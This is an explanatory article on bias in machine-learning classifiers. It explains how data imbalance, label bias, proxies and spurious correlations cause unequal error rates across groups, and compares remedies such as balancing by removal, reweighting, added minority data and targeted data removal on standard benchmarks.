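# Removing biased training data or adding data for underrepresented groups: how each affects unfair machine-learning models

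## How training data leads to unequal error rates

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Its developers assemble training data, a collection of past cases, each with a label giving the answer the model should produce. An algorithm then adjusts the model until its answers come close to the labels. Hospitals use such models to read X-rays, and city governments have used them to choose which welfare claims to check.

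Unfair machine-learning models often make more errors on some groups of people than on others. A group here is any part of the population for which one counts errors separately, such as women or patients over 55. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers across five commercial speech-recognition systems. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested face searches on the Police National Database, the false-match rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, as Quinn reported in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The Home Office responded by procuring a different algorithm, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

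An owner who can retrain the model can also change its training data. Removing examples may help if they push the model towards its errors, while adding examples may help if the model had too few from the group for which it makes more errors.

### Standard training and the average

Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation in the technical literature, searches for the version of the model with the smallest average error over all the training examples. Every example counts equally, so each group affects the average in proportion to its size. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) write the overall error as a sum of the groups' errors, each weighted by that group's share.

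Suppose a data set holds 10,000 records, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. A is the majority group and B the minority group, terms that refer only to the number of training examples and not to the size of either group in the population. Suppose also that a model trained on these records is tested on 10,000 new ones with the same mix, and makes errors on 9.1% of A's records and 13.3% of B's. That is 819 errors for A and 133 for B, or 952 in all, which gives an overall error rate of 9.5%. The overall rate is close to A's and does not show that B's rate is nearly 50% higher than A's.

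Suppose the training records show the same counts, and a small change to the model would correct 100 errors in A while causing 90 new ones in B. Standard training favours the change because total errors fall from 952 to 942, even though B's error rate rises from 13.3% to 22.3%.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this outcome representation disparity, meaning high accuracy overall but low accuracy for a minority. In one of their examples, every member of one group has the value −1 and every member of the other has +1. The model must give the same output for everybody, and its loss (the penalty that training minimizes) is the squared distance between that output and the person's value. With groups of equal size, the best output is 0 and each group's loss is 1. With the 9-to-1 mix of the invented data, and the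 majority at −1, the best output moves to −0.8. The majority's loss drops to 0.04 and the minority's rises to 3.24, although every record is correct and the average loss has improved from 1 to 0.36. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) describes a similar effect in linear models, where standard training produces a model closer to the majority's pattern as the minority's share of the data falls.

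The extra weight on group A raises the error rate for group B only when the model applies one rule to both groups and the groups need different rules. If the same pattern holds in both, a rule fitted mostly to A also fits B.

The disparity can also grow over time, because people tend to stop using a product that works badly for them and so stop supplying data. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, with users leaving in proportion to the errors they encountered. Chance fluctuations made one group larger, each retraining favoured that group a little more, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost no examples from the other.

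### How to measure the gap

The crudest measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group for which it is least accurate. In the invented data, worst-group accuracy is 86.7%, while average accuracy is 90.5%.

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake whose consequences can differ greatly. Suppose the records are patients, and 1,800 people in A and 200 in B have the disease the model should detect. If it misses 360 of the sick patients in A and 70 in B, its false negative rate, the share of real cases it misses, is 20% for A and 35% for B. The remaining errors are false alarms, which affect 6.4% of the healthy people in A and 7.9% in B. Most of the inequality is therefore in missed disease. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites work showing this pattern in chest X-ray models, which underdiagnosed female patients, Black patients and patients of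 low socioeconomic status more often than others.

The equal opportunity gap measures the same inequality as the difference between two groups in the share of real cases that the model finds, here 80% minus 65%, or 15 percentage points. The idea comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). In lending, for example, it means that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. A stricter condition in the same paper, equalised odds, also requires equal false alarm rates.

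Their definition treats a positive prediction as desirable, but sometimes it is undesirable. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past live police cameras in Essex and found that the system was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than other participants. Among people on a watchlist, the group with the higher detection rate bears the burden.

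Which group a model appears to treat unfairly can depend on how its errors are measured. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed a model that Amsterdam built to flag welfare applications for investigation. Among applicants who gave no cause for investigation, the city's first model flagged 43.88% of non-Dutch people and 25.86% of Dutch people, so by this measure it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. Among the applicants it flagged, however, the flag was wrong for 39.60% of the Dutch and 33.33% of the non-Dutch, which made the model unfair to Dutch applicants by that measure.

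All of these measures require group labels, which record each case's group and are separate from the labels the model has to predict.

### Five faults in data

The most familiar fault in training data is a shortage of examples from one group. When there are few records from group B, the model gives B little weight and has few examples from which to learn patterns particular to B. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, traced bias in diagnostic models to the mix of men and women in the images. Such shortages can have a long history. Researchers used to study mainly male patients, as *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* recounts, and doctors underdiagnosed heart attacks in women, whose symptoms can differ from men's. The review *Dermoscopy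 at an Inflection Point* reports that Daneshjou and colleagues found that dermatology AI systems performed worse on darker skin, and that further training on targeted images narrowed the gap. The number of examples a group needs varies by task, and Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, think that researchers blame a shortage of examples too readily.

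Label bias can affect even a well-represented group, whose labels may be wrong more often than other groups' or wrong in a particular direction. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm of a kind health systems use to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted health care costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on treating them, and at any given risk score they were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

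Comparing error rates would not have exposed this fault, since the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out. Worst-group accuracy and the equal opportunity gap are both calculated as if the recorded label were correct. More records of the same kind would have the same fault, and Rolf and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data more thoroughly is unlikely to fix a measurement problem.

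In a spurious correlation, a feature goes together with the label in most of the training data but not in every group. Researchers often test remedies on two image collections that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues set up for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). One of them, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a model can classify most of them from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough unusual cases to measure error rates on them reliably.

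CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs used to test whether a model can tell blond hair from dark. Blond hair is correlated with being female in this collection, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A group is a combination of the label and the misleading feature, such as "blond and male". Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues use a variant of CelebA with age as the label, in which old men and young women are overrepresented. A model that relies on sex to predict age will do badly on old women and young men.

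Standard training reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. On the training images, the same networks were right at least 99.9% of the time even for the worst group, so the weakness appeared only with new images. A large network can fit a few dozen exceptions one by one and still rely on the background. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty that kept the Waterbirds network from fitting everything, which made the trade-off described earlier visible in training. Standard training now got 35.7% of the worst group's training images and 21.3% of its test images right, while average test accuracy stayed at 95.7%. With the same penalty, a method that minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%. The outcome therefore depends on the training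 objective as well as the data.

Waterbirds was constructed deliberately, so it is good evidence about the mechanism but poor evidence about how common the fault is in ordinary data. It also contains labelling errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still relies on both collections but adds results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

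Leaving sex or ethnicity out of the data does not prevent unequal treatment, because other features, called proxies, usually allow a model to infer the missing one, as Hardt and colleagues explain. The city of Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for fraud risk with a model that appeared to discriminate by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity, as *rotterdam risk score* notes. Ceccon and colleagues measured the strength of proxies by training a second model to predict group membership from the remaining features, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. This model scored 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays and 0.69 for ethnicity in COMPAS, a data set about reoffending. Proxies do the most damage when combined with label bias, because they let the model apply the errors in a group's labels to that group. Developers can delete a column that reveals sex from a table,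 but an X-ray has no such column.

The last fault is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it meets in use. *Machine learning for medical imaging* warns that the common practice of testing a model on a random part of the same collection hides this difference. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that in a 2019 skin-lesion challenge, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy, which gives every diagnosis equal weight, fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on images closer to the variety seen in clinics. A shift may also affect only one group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of bird species within the minority group of the Waterbirds dataset, the worst-group accuracy of one existing method dropped by about 34.7%.

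Real data sets can have several faults at once, as Amsterdam's welfare model shows. Its labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. None of the model's 15 features named nationality or sex, but the designers knew that some could act as proxies for them. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries. In a first trial, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens. The city then reweighted the training records by nationality, and much of that gap disappeared. In a live pilot between June and August 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city shelved the project that November. Lighthouse Reports attributes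 the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low, which is unsurprising given the training mix, but found the reversal between groups harder to explain.

### The remedies

Two of the remedies remove data. Balancing by removal discards random examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which in the invented data would remove 8,000 of group A's 9,000 records. Targeted removal, which Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues propose in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, discards only the examples that appear to raise a group's error. It finds them by data attribution, which estimates how much each training example changes a given prediction.

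Developers can add data by collecting new examples from the group for which the model performs poorly. Reweighting makes some existing records count for more without adding any, so each record from group B might count nine times. Developers can also create artificial examples, called synthetic data, by interpolating between real ones or using a generative model.

Removing training data is different from pruning a neural network. A network computes its answers with a large set of numerical weights, and pruning deletes some of those weights or whole units, usually to make the network smaller and faster. Removing data instead changes the examples the model learns from, without altering its structure. The two are easy to confuse because some researchers call discarding training examples "data pruning".

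## The case for cutting every group to the same size

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) formally describes balancing by removal, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest before standard training begins. Each group then counts equally in the average error. In the invented data, one change to the model corrected 100 errors in group A and caused 90 in group B. Among the 1,000 A records that remain after balancing, the same change would correct only about 11 errors while still causing 90 in group B, so standard training would not make it.

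Removing data can also break a spurious correlation. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. If every other combination of bird and background is also cut to 56 images, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the background no longer helps a model tell the birds apart.

Cutting every group to the size of the smallest can discard nearly all of the training data. In Waterbirds, it leaves 224 of 4,795 training images. In CelebA, where blond men are the smallest group, it leaves 5,548 images split equally among four groups and removes 97% of the data.

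In experiments, discarding majority data often raises worst-group accuracy. Learning theory gives reason to expect harm instead, since a model's expected error should fall as its training set grows. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, point out that the usual proofs cannot account for any benefit. Those proofs put an upper bound on the error of the worst model that still fits every training example. With fewer examples, more models fit, so the worst model's error can rise but not fall.

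### Results on four benchmarks

By 2021 researchers had proposed many elaborate methods for raising worst-group accuracy. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared some of the best known with plain balancing in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tested the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In CivilComments, a model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The misleading feature in MultiNLI is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which makes a contradiction more likely.

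The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent from Idrissi and colleagues. The shares of data kept follow from their group counts.

| Data set | Training data kept after removal | Standard training | Balancing by removal | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 3% | 79.7 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 85.5 | 89.1 | 87.6 |
| CivilComments | 19% | 61.3 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| MultiNLI | 4% | 67.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |

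The best alternative to removal was group-robust training, which minimises the worst group's loss, on CelebA and MultiNLI, and reweighting by group on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Removal and the best alternative differed by no more than the variation between repeated runs on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. A model trained on 3% of CelebA therefore did about as well on its worst group as one trained on the whole dataset with group-robust training.

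Standard training does much better here than in the earlier experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate set of examples with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four collections fell by 15.6 points for standard training and 10.4 for removal. Careful selection can therefore produce a good part of the improvement that a less thorough comparison would attribute to removal. Removal still beat standard training by 5.3 points on average when the settings for both were chosen equally carefully.

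Removing data also made training faster and more stable. One pass through the training data took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for standard and group-robust training. Other methods needed regularization, such as stopping early, to keep the network from fitting its examples too closely. With only weak regularization, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting by group and 10.3 for group-robust training, but by 1.5 for removal. Idrissi and colleagues advised practitioners to try removal first and questioned the habit of responding to every failure with more data. They also suspected that the benchmarks might be too easy, since so few examples were enough to do well on them.

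MultiNLI is the clear exception. Removal did slightly better there than standard training but trailed group-robust training by 9.1 points. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the misleading feature was too rare to justify removing so much data. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the training pairs, so even a model that relies on them has to learn a good deal about meaning. Balancing completely removes the link between negation and contradiction, but it also discards about 197,000 of the 206,000 pairs from which the model could have learned about meaning.

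Lost data may be only part of the reason that cutting groups to the same size can lower accuracy. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples while holding the total constant. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy still declined as the groups approached equal size. They explain this by citing an earlier finding that the best mix for MultiNLI has more examples from the majority groups. Equal shares are convenient but not guaranteed to suit a particular task.

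Removal also fell short of the best method on two image collections with unequal classes in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023). Removal reached 84.6% accuracy against the best method's 87.8% on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and 53.1% against 59.5% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

### How a larger group moves the boundary

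Chaudhuri and colleagues explain why removing data helps by examining the boundary a model draws between two classes. Large networks usually fit their training data perfectly, so many boundaries separate the training examples without error. For simple linear models, ordinary training tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Only those examples determine its position. They are the extreme members of each class, and they are usually more extreme in a larger class.

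The effect is easiest to see when each example is a single number. Suppose the majority class is centred on −4 and the minority class on +4, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes have the same shape, so the fairest boundary is at 0. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the rightmost majority example and the leftmost minority example.

In a bell curve, about one value in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the centre, and one in 9,000 lies more than 3.69 above it. The most extreme members of classes with 1,000 and 9,000 examples will therefore lie roughly those distances from the centre.

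| Training examples | Rightmost majority example | Leftmost minority example | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 majority, 1,000 minority | −0.31 | +0.91 | +0.30 |
| 1,000 majority, 1,000 minority | −0.91 | +0.91 | 0 |

With all the data, the boundary moves 0.30 into the minority's side. About 11 in 100,000 new minority cases then fall on the wrong side, compared with 3 in 100,000 when the boundary is at 0. Discarding 8,000 majority examples returns the boundary to 0. Results would vary from sample to sample, but on average the boundary shifts towards the smaller class.

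In general, the boundary moves by half the difference between the two reaches. For a bell curve, the reach of *n* examples grows roughly as the square root of 2 log *n*. This growth is slow but has no limit, so a large enough imbalance always shifts the boundary.

A uniform distribution behaves differently because it has no tails. Suppose the values in each class are spread evenly over an interval that ends half a unit from the centre. With a thousand examples, the outermost is already about a thousandth of a unit from the end. Another 8,000 can extend the range only by that much, so the boundary hardly moves and removal has nothing to correct. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that removal cannot be reliably better in this case, because there is a fixed chance that it leaves the worst class with a higher error than keeping all the data would.

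When the imbalance lies between groups inside each class, the boundary tilts instead of sliding. In a plot with the bird (the true signal) on the horizontal axis and the background (the misleading feature) on the vertical axis, the fairest boundary is a vertical line, which ignores the background. The two majority groups, waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, occupy opposite corners, and their extreme members tilt the line so that it depends partly on the background. If the majority groups extend far enough beyond the minority groups, standard training tends towards the boundary that would be best if the minority groups did not exist. Cutting the groups to the same size then gives a lower worst-group error than standard training, with high probability. With uniform distributions, standard training finds the vertical line without any data being removed.

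This account also suggests why discarding examples might work when reweighting does not. Counting an example nine times does not move a maximum-margin boundary, as Idrissi and colleagues note, because the example stays in the same place. Discarding majority examples can move the boundary by removing the ones that hold it in the wrong position.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the mathematical argument. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained networks normally on Waterbirds and CelebA, then refitted only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when the last layer could use only four summary features, which is closer to the low-dimensional setting of the theory. The distributions of the leading features had long tails, unlike a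 uniform distribution. These results fit the explanation but would also fit others, and Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude only that the effect "might contribute" to the success of removing data.

Hill and colleagues tested the idea more directly and found little evidence for it. If the margin mattered, groups with larger margins should have higher accuracy. The correlation between margin and accuracy was below 0.3 for every group in Waterbirds and close to zero in CivilComments, though it reached about 0.5 in CelebA. Training also approached the maximum-margin boundary so slowly that it had not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps. The geometric argument holds for the models in the proofs, but networks trained for a normal length of time probably benefit from removal for some other reason as well.

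### How little the majority's data may be worth

Chatterji and colleagues ask how much any method could learn about the minority from the majority's examples. They measure excess error, the error above that of the best possible model, and consider the best method on the hardest problem their assumptions allow.

The assumptions are that each example has one feature, a number between 0 and 1, and one of two labels. The distributions change little between nearby values of the feature but can otherwise take any shape. The method has access to each training example's group. The training data contain more examples from one group than the other, while the test data are split equally between the two.

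In the simplest version the groups are the two labels themselves. The excess error of any method is then at least

(1/600) × *n*^(−1/3),

where *n* is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear. Even a method with unlimited majority data, and so with perfect knowledge of where that class lies, would still not know where the minority is the more likely of the two. With 1,000 minority examples the limit is only about 0.017 percentage points, so it is no guide to the errors of a real model. Its value lies in the rate. To halve the limit one needs eight times as many minority examples, and no quantity of majority examples will do it.

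The other version is closer to groups such as men and women. The relation between feature and label is the same in both groups, but the groups have different ranges of the feature. Here the result depends on their overlap, written τ, which is 0 if the groups have no values in common and 1 if their distributions are identical. With *N* majority examples, the excess error is at least

1 / (200 × (*n*(2 − τ) + *N*τ)^(1/3)).

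For the invented data, *n* is 1,000 and *N* is 9,000. With no overlap, the sum inside the outer brackets is 2,000, and it would stay at 2,000 even if group A had nine million records. With complete overlap, the sum is 10,000, and every record counts equally, whichever group it comes from. The majority's data are almost no use when the overlap is much smaller than the ratio of minority to majority examples, which is one to nine here.

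Finally, Chatterji and colleagues show that removal does about as well as these limits permit. They remove data until the groups are the same size, divide the range of the feature into intervals, and predict the most common label in each. The excess error of this crude method is at most a constant times *n*^(−1/3). When the groups are the labels, or when they hardly overlap, no other method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. When the groups overlap heavily, removal discards information that a better method could use.

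The theorem shows that majority data may be of no use, but not that discarding them helps. A method that keeps them could perform equally well. The theorem also covers only the worst case. Real problems usually have more structure than smoothness alone, and Chatterji and colleagues leave open the possibility that a method could exploit it.

Researchers disagree about how much groups overlap in practice. Chatterji and colleagues think the overlap in real data is unlikely to be large enough to make majority examples useful. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that balancing by gender or race made little difference to two radiology models, as one would expect if those groups overlapped substantially.

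The theorem supports collecting minority data at least as strongly as discarding majority data, since only new minority examples lower the limit when overlap is small. Chatterji and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, on which they trained networks by methods that gave dogs extra weight. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test by about 6%, while adding only cats brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered it. Adding both, at five cats to every dog, was less than 2% better than adding the dogs alone.

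### Newer tests, including pre-trained models

Developers now usually start with a model already trained on a large general data set and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. Idrissi and colleagues used only pre-trained networks, which may be why 224 bird photographs were enough. *DeconDTN-Toolkit (2026)*, which describes software for testing model robustness, cites work from 2024 in which fine-tuning on a small balanced data set could produce much more robust models than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced one.

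Refitting only the last layer wastes less data, because the full data set still shapes the rest of the network and the developer balances only a smaller set held back for the final step. Hill and colleagues used this technique to test whether the gain came from balance itself or from another part of the process. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the main training and the last layer, while keeping the amount of data in each constant. Refitting brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the main training data. On CivilComments, a refitted last layer had almost the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at the same ratio. This is good evidence that balance helps on these benchmarks, whatever the mechanism.

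*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a very different kind of model. TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables of data, takes the training records as input each time it makes a prediction instead of adjusting to them beforehand. The experiments varied the number of majority-class records while keeping the number of minority records fixed. As the majority grew, accuracy on the worse class fell but the average of the two classes' accuracies stayed about the same, so the extra records shifted errors from one class to the other without reducing them overall. Once the majority had fewer records than the minority, the average dropped quickly, which supports stopping at equal size. However, these groups were classes, and the result may not carry over to groups of people within a class.

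Recent theory is less favourable to removal. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) compares removal with giving the minority class more weight when refitting a model's last layer. Removal produced much higher error for both classes when the model had many parameters per training example. Cutting the invented data from 10,000 records to 2,000 multiplies that ratio by five, and the increase is larger when the minority is rarer. With plentiful data, the two methods perform equally.

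*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a related trade-off between removing majority-class examples and enlarging the minority class by copying or inventing examples. Enlarging the minority class adds the risk that it misrepresents the real one. Removal avoids this risk, but its main error term is larger because the model trains on fewer examples.

### Group labels, overall accuracy and very small groups

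Cutting groups to the same size requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Without that information, an obvious substitute is to balance the classes, since every training set already has class labels. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) show in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that this can help or harm, depending on which classes contain the small groups. In CelebA, blond men belong to the smaller class, blond people, so cutting the larger class keeps all of them and increases their share of the data. In Waterbirds, the larger class, landbirds, includes a small group of 184 landbirds over water. Cutting the class to less than a third of its size leaves about 56 of them, and worst-group accuracy falls.

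Idrissi and colleagues found even worse results for balancing classes by removing data. On CivilComments, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.2%, ten points below standard training, and they advise against it. LaBonte and colleagues proposed a compromise that discards only part of the larger class and samples the smaller one more often to make up the difference. It did better than either removal or more frequent sampling alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

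Refitting the last layer requires group labels only for the held-back set, but someone still has to supply them. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also try to limit labelling in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*. They use a small set of group-labelled examples to decide how much weight to give each example without a group label, and report worst-group accuracy one point higher on average than the best earlier method that used the same number of group labels.

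Even with group labels, developers must still choose which groups to balance. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) applied resampling to four data sets with various definitions of the groups. Resampling raised worst-group accuracy under some definitions, but under others it lowered that accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) argue from theory that balanced data often differ from the data that would exist if only the unwanted link were missing, and that balancing can interfere with other remedies. They recommend working out what causes what in the data before discarding any.

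The effect on overall accuracy depends on how common the minority is where the model will be used. In the experiments by Chaudhuri and colleagues, average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 89% to 93%, because the combinations that are rare in training make up half of the test images. On CelebA, where blond men appear in about 85 of every 10,000 images, it fell from 95% to 91%. If 10,000 new images had the same mix, and blond men were the worst group under standard training, errors on blond men would fall from 54 to 14 or fewer, while errors on everybody else would rise from about 446 to at least 886. The extra errors hardly matter for hair colour, but a hospital would have good reason to refuse the same trade in a test for a disease, even though it narrowed the gap between groups.

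Balancing discards more data when one group is very small, because every other group is cut to that group's size. If the invented data also contained a group C with 20 records, balancing would leave 60 records out of 10,020, and group B, already the worse served of the two large groups, would lose 980 of its 1,000. Dividing people by several traits at once, such as age and sex, quickly produces groups this small. A developer can merge them, at the risk of hiding the people with the highest error rate, or leave them out of the balancing. Targeted removal avoids this problem because it doesn't need to make the groups equal in size.

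## The case for removing only the examples that cause the errors

Balancing a dataset by removing majority-group records discards harmless records along with any that cause errors. If a few hundred of group A's 9,000 records cause most of group B's extra errors, targeted removal can discard those and keep the rest. The approach depends on whether a small share of the data causes most of the extra errors, and whether developers can find that share with reasonable effort.

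### Estimating the effect of one example

The most direct form of data attribution is to train the model twice, with and without a given training example, and compare the predictions. Jain and colleagues express a prediction as log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's confidence in the correct label. A confidence of 50% gives 0, and 90% gives about 2.2. Suppose this value is 1.2 for a photograph of an old woman when the model trains on all the data, and 1.5 when one training image is left out. That image's score for the photograph is −0.3, meaning it lowers the model's confidence in the correct label.

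With 50,000 training images, the direct method would need 50,000 extra training runs. Jain and colleagues instead estimate the scores with TRAK, a gradient-based technique that takes less computation. A network's gradient on an example measures how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect its confidence in the correct label. Training on one example tends to raise the network's confidence on another if their gradients are similar, and to lower it if their gradients point in opposite directions.

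The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the training data.
2. Compute its gradient on every training example and on every example in a separate validation set, then compress each gradient into a shorter list of numbers, *g*, by multiplying it by a random matrix.
3. Score training example *i* for validation example *z* as *g*(*z*)ᵀ *G*⁻¹ *g*(*i*) × (1 − *p*), where *G* is the sum of *g*(*j*)*g*(*j*)ᵀ over all training examples *j*.
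4. Repeat with newly trained models, typically 100 of them, and average the scores.

The matrix *G*⁻¹ reduces an example's credit for teaching what many others also teach. The factor 1 − *p* shrinks the score when the model is already confident.

TRAK also assumes that the effects of individual examples add up, so a developer can estimate the model's output after removing 1,000 examples by subtracting their 1,000 scores from the original output. This is an approximation, but it lets the developer choose which examples to remove before retraining.

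### From scores to a smaller training set

Jain and colleagues call their method Data Debiasing with Datamodels, or D3M. It needs group labels for the validation set but not for the much larger training set. For each training example, it first averages the scores over the validation examples in each group. If a training example has a score of +0.2 for one validation example in group B and −1.0 for another, its average score for the two is −0.4.

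D3M then combines the group averages, giving more weight to groups on which the original model has a higher loss. The combined score of training example *i* is

*A*ᵢ = Σ exp(β*ℓ*_g) *τ*_g,ᵢ / Σ exp(β*ℓ*_g),

where both sums run over the groups, *ℓ*_g is the model's average loss on group *g*, and *τ*_g,ᵢ is the example's average effect on that group. Jain and colleagues set the constant β to 1 and did not tune it.

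Suppose the original model's loss is 0.3 on group A and 1.0 on group B. The exponentials of these losses are 1.35 and 2.72, so A gets 33% of the weight and B gets 67%. The table applies these weights to five invented records.

| Training record | Effect on A | Effect on B | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from A | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.27 | Keep |
| 2, from A | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.10 | Remove |
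| 3, from A | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.03 | Keep |
| 4, from B | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.37 | Keep |
| 5, from B, wrong label | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.23 | Remove |

The last steps are to discard every example with a negative combined score and retrain. This removes record 5, even though it belongs to the smaller group, and keeps record 3, which harms group B, because its benefit to A slightly outweighs that harm. The choice of β can change which borderline records are removed. At β = 0, both groups would count equally, and record 2 would stay with a score of +0.05. With a very large β, only B would count, and record 3 would be removed too. Jain and colleagues avoid very large values because a model may perform badly on more than one group.

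Removing every example with a negative score is convenient, but it tends to discard slightly too many. A developer can instead try several cut-offs and keep the one that gives the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, though this requires retraining the model for each cut-off.

### Results on four tasks

Jain and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two tasks based on CelebA. CelebA-Blond is the hair-colour task. In CelebA-Age, the label is age, and the training data contain 40,000 images of young women and old men but only 10,000 of old women and young men. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

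| Task | Standard training | Balancing by removal | D3M | D3M without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7 | 68.5 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Waterbirds | 57.9 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 81.0 |
| MultiNLI | 67.2 | 67.8 | 76.0 | 75.0 |

D3M outperformed balancing on all four tasks, by 7 to 8 points on CelebA-Age and MultiNLI and by less than 2 on the others. On MultiNLI, balancing discards nearly all the data, and the average of the groups' accuracies fell from 80.9% under standard training to 73.6%. D3M avoided this loss by keeping most of the data, and its average was 81.5%.

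On CelebA-Age, balancing removes 30,000 images. Jain and colleagues report correcting the model's bias with D3M by removing 10,000, but their introduction describes this as 2.4 times fewer than balancing, which would be 12,500. They do not explain the difference. The negative-score rule removes more images than the best number, so the larger figure may come from that rule, but this is a guess. By either figure, D3M removed less than half as many images as balancing.

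D3M outperformed methods that use the same group labels except on Waterbirds, where refitting the network's last layer on balanced validation data reached 89.0%. The validation set has 133 images from the worst group, compared with 56 in the training set, and refitting can learn from them directly, while D3M uses them only for scoring. Among methods that require group labels for all the training data, reweighting tied with D3M on CelebA-Age, and group-robust training beat it on CelebA-Blond (90.6%) and MultiNLI (77.7%).

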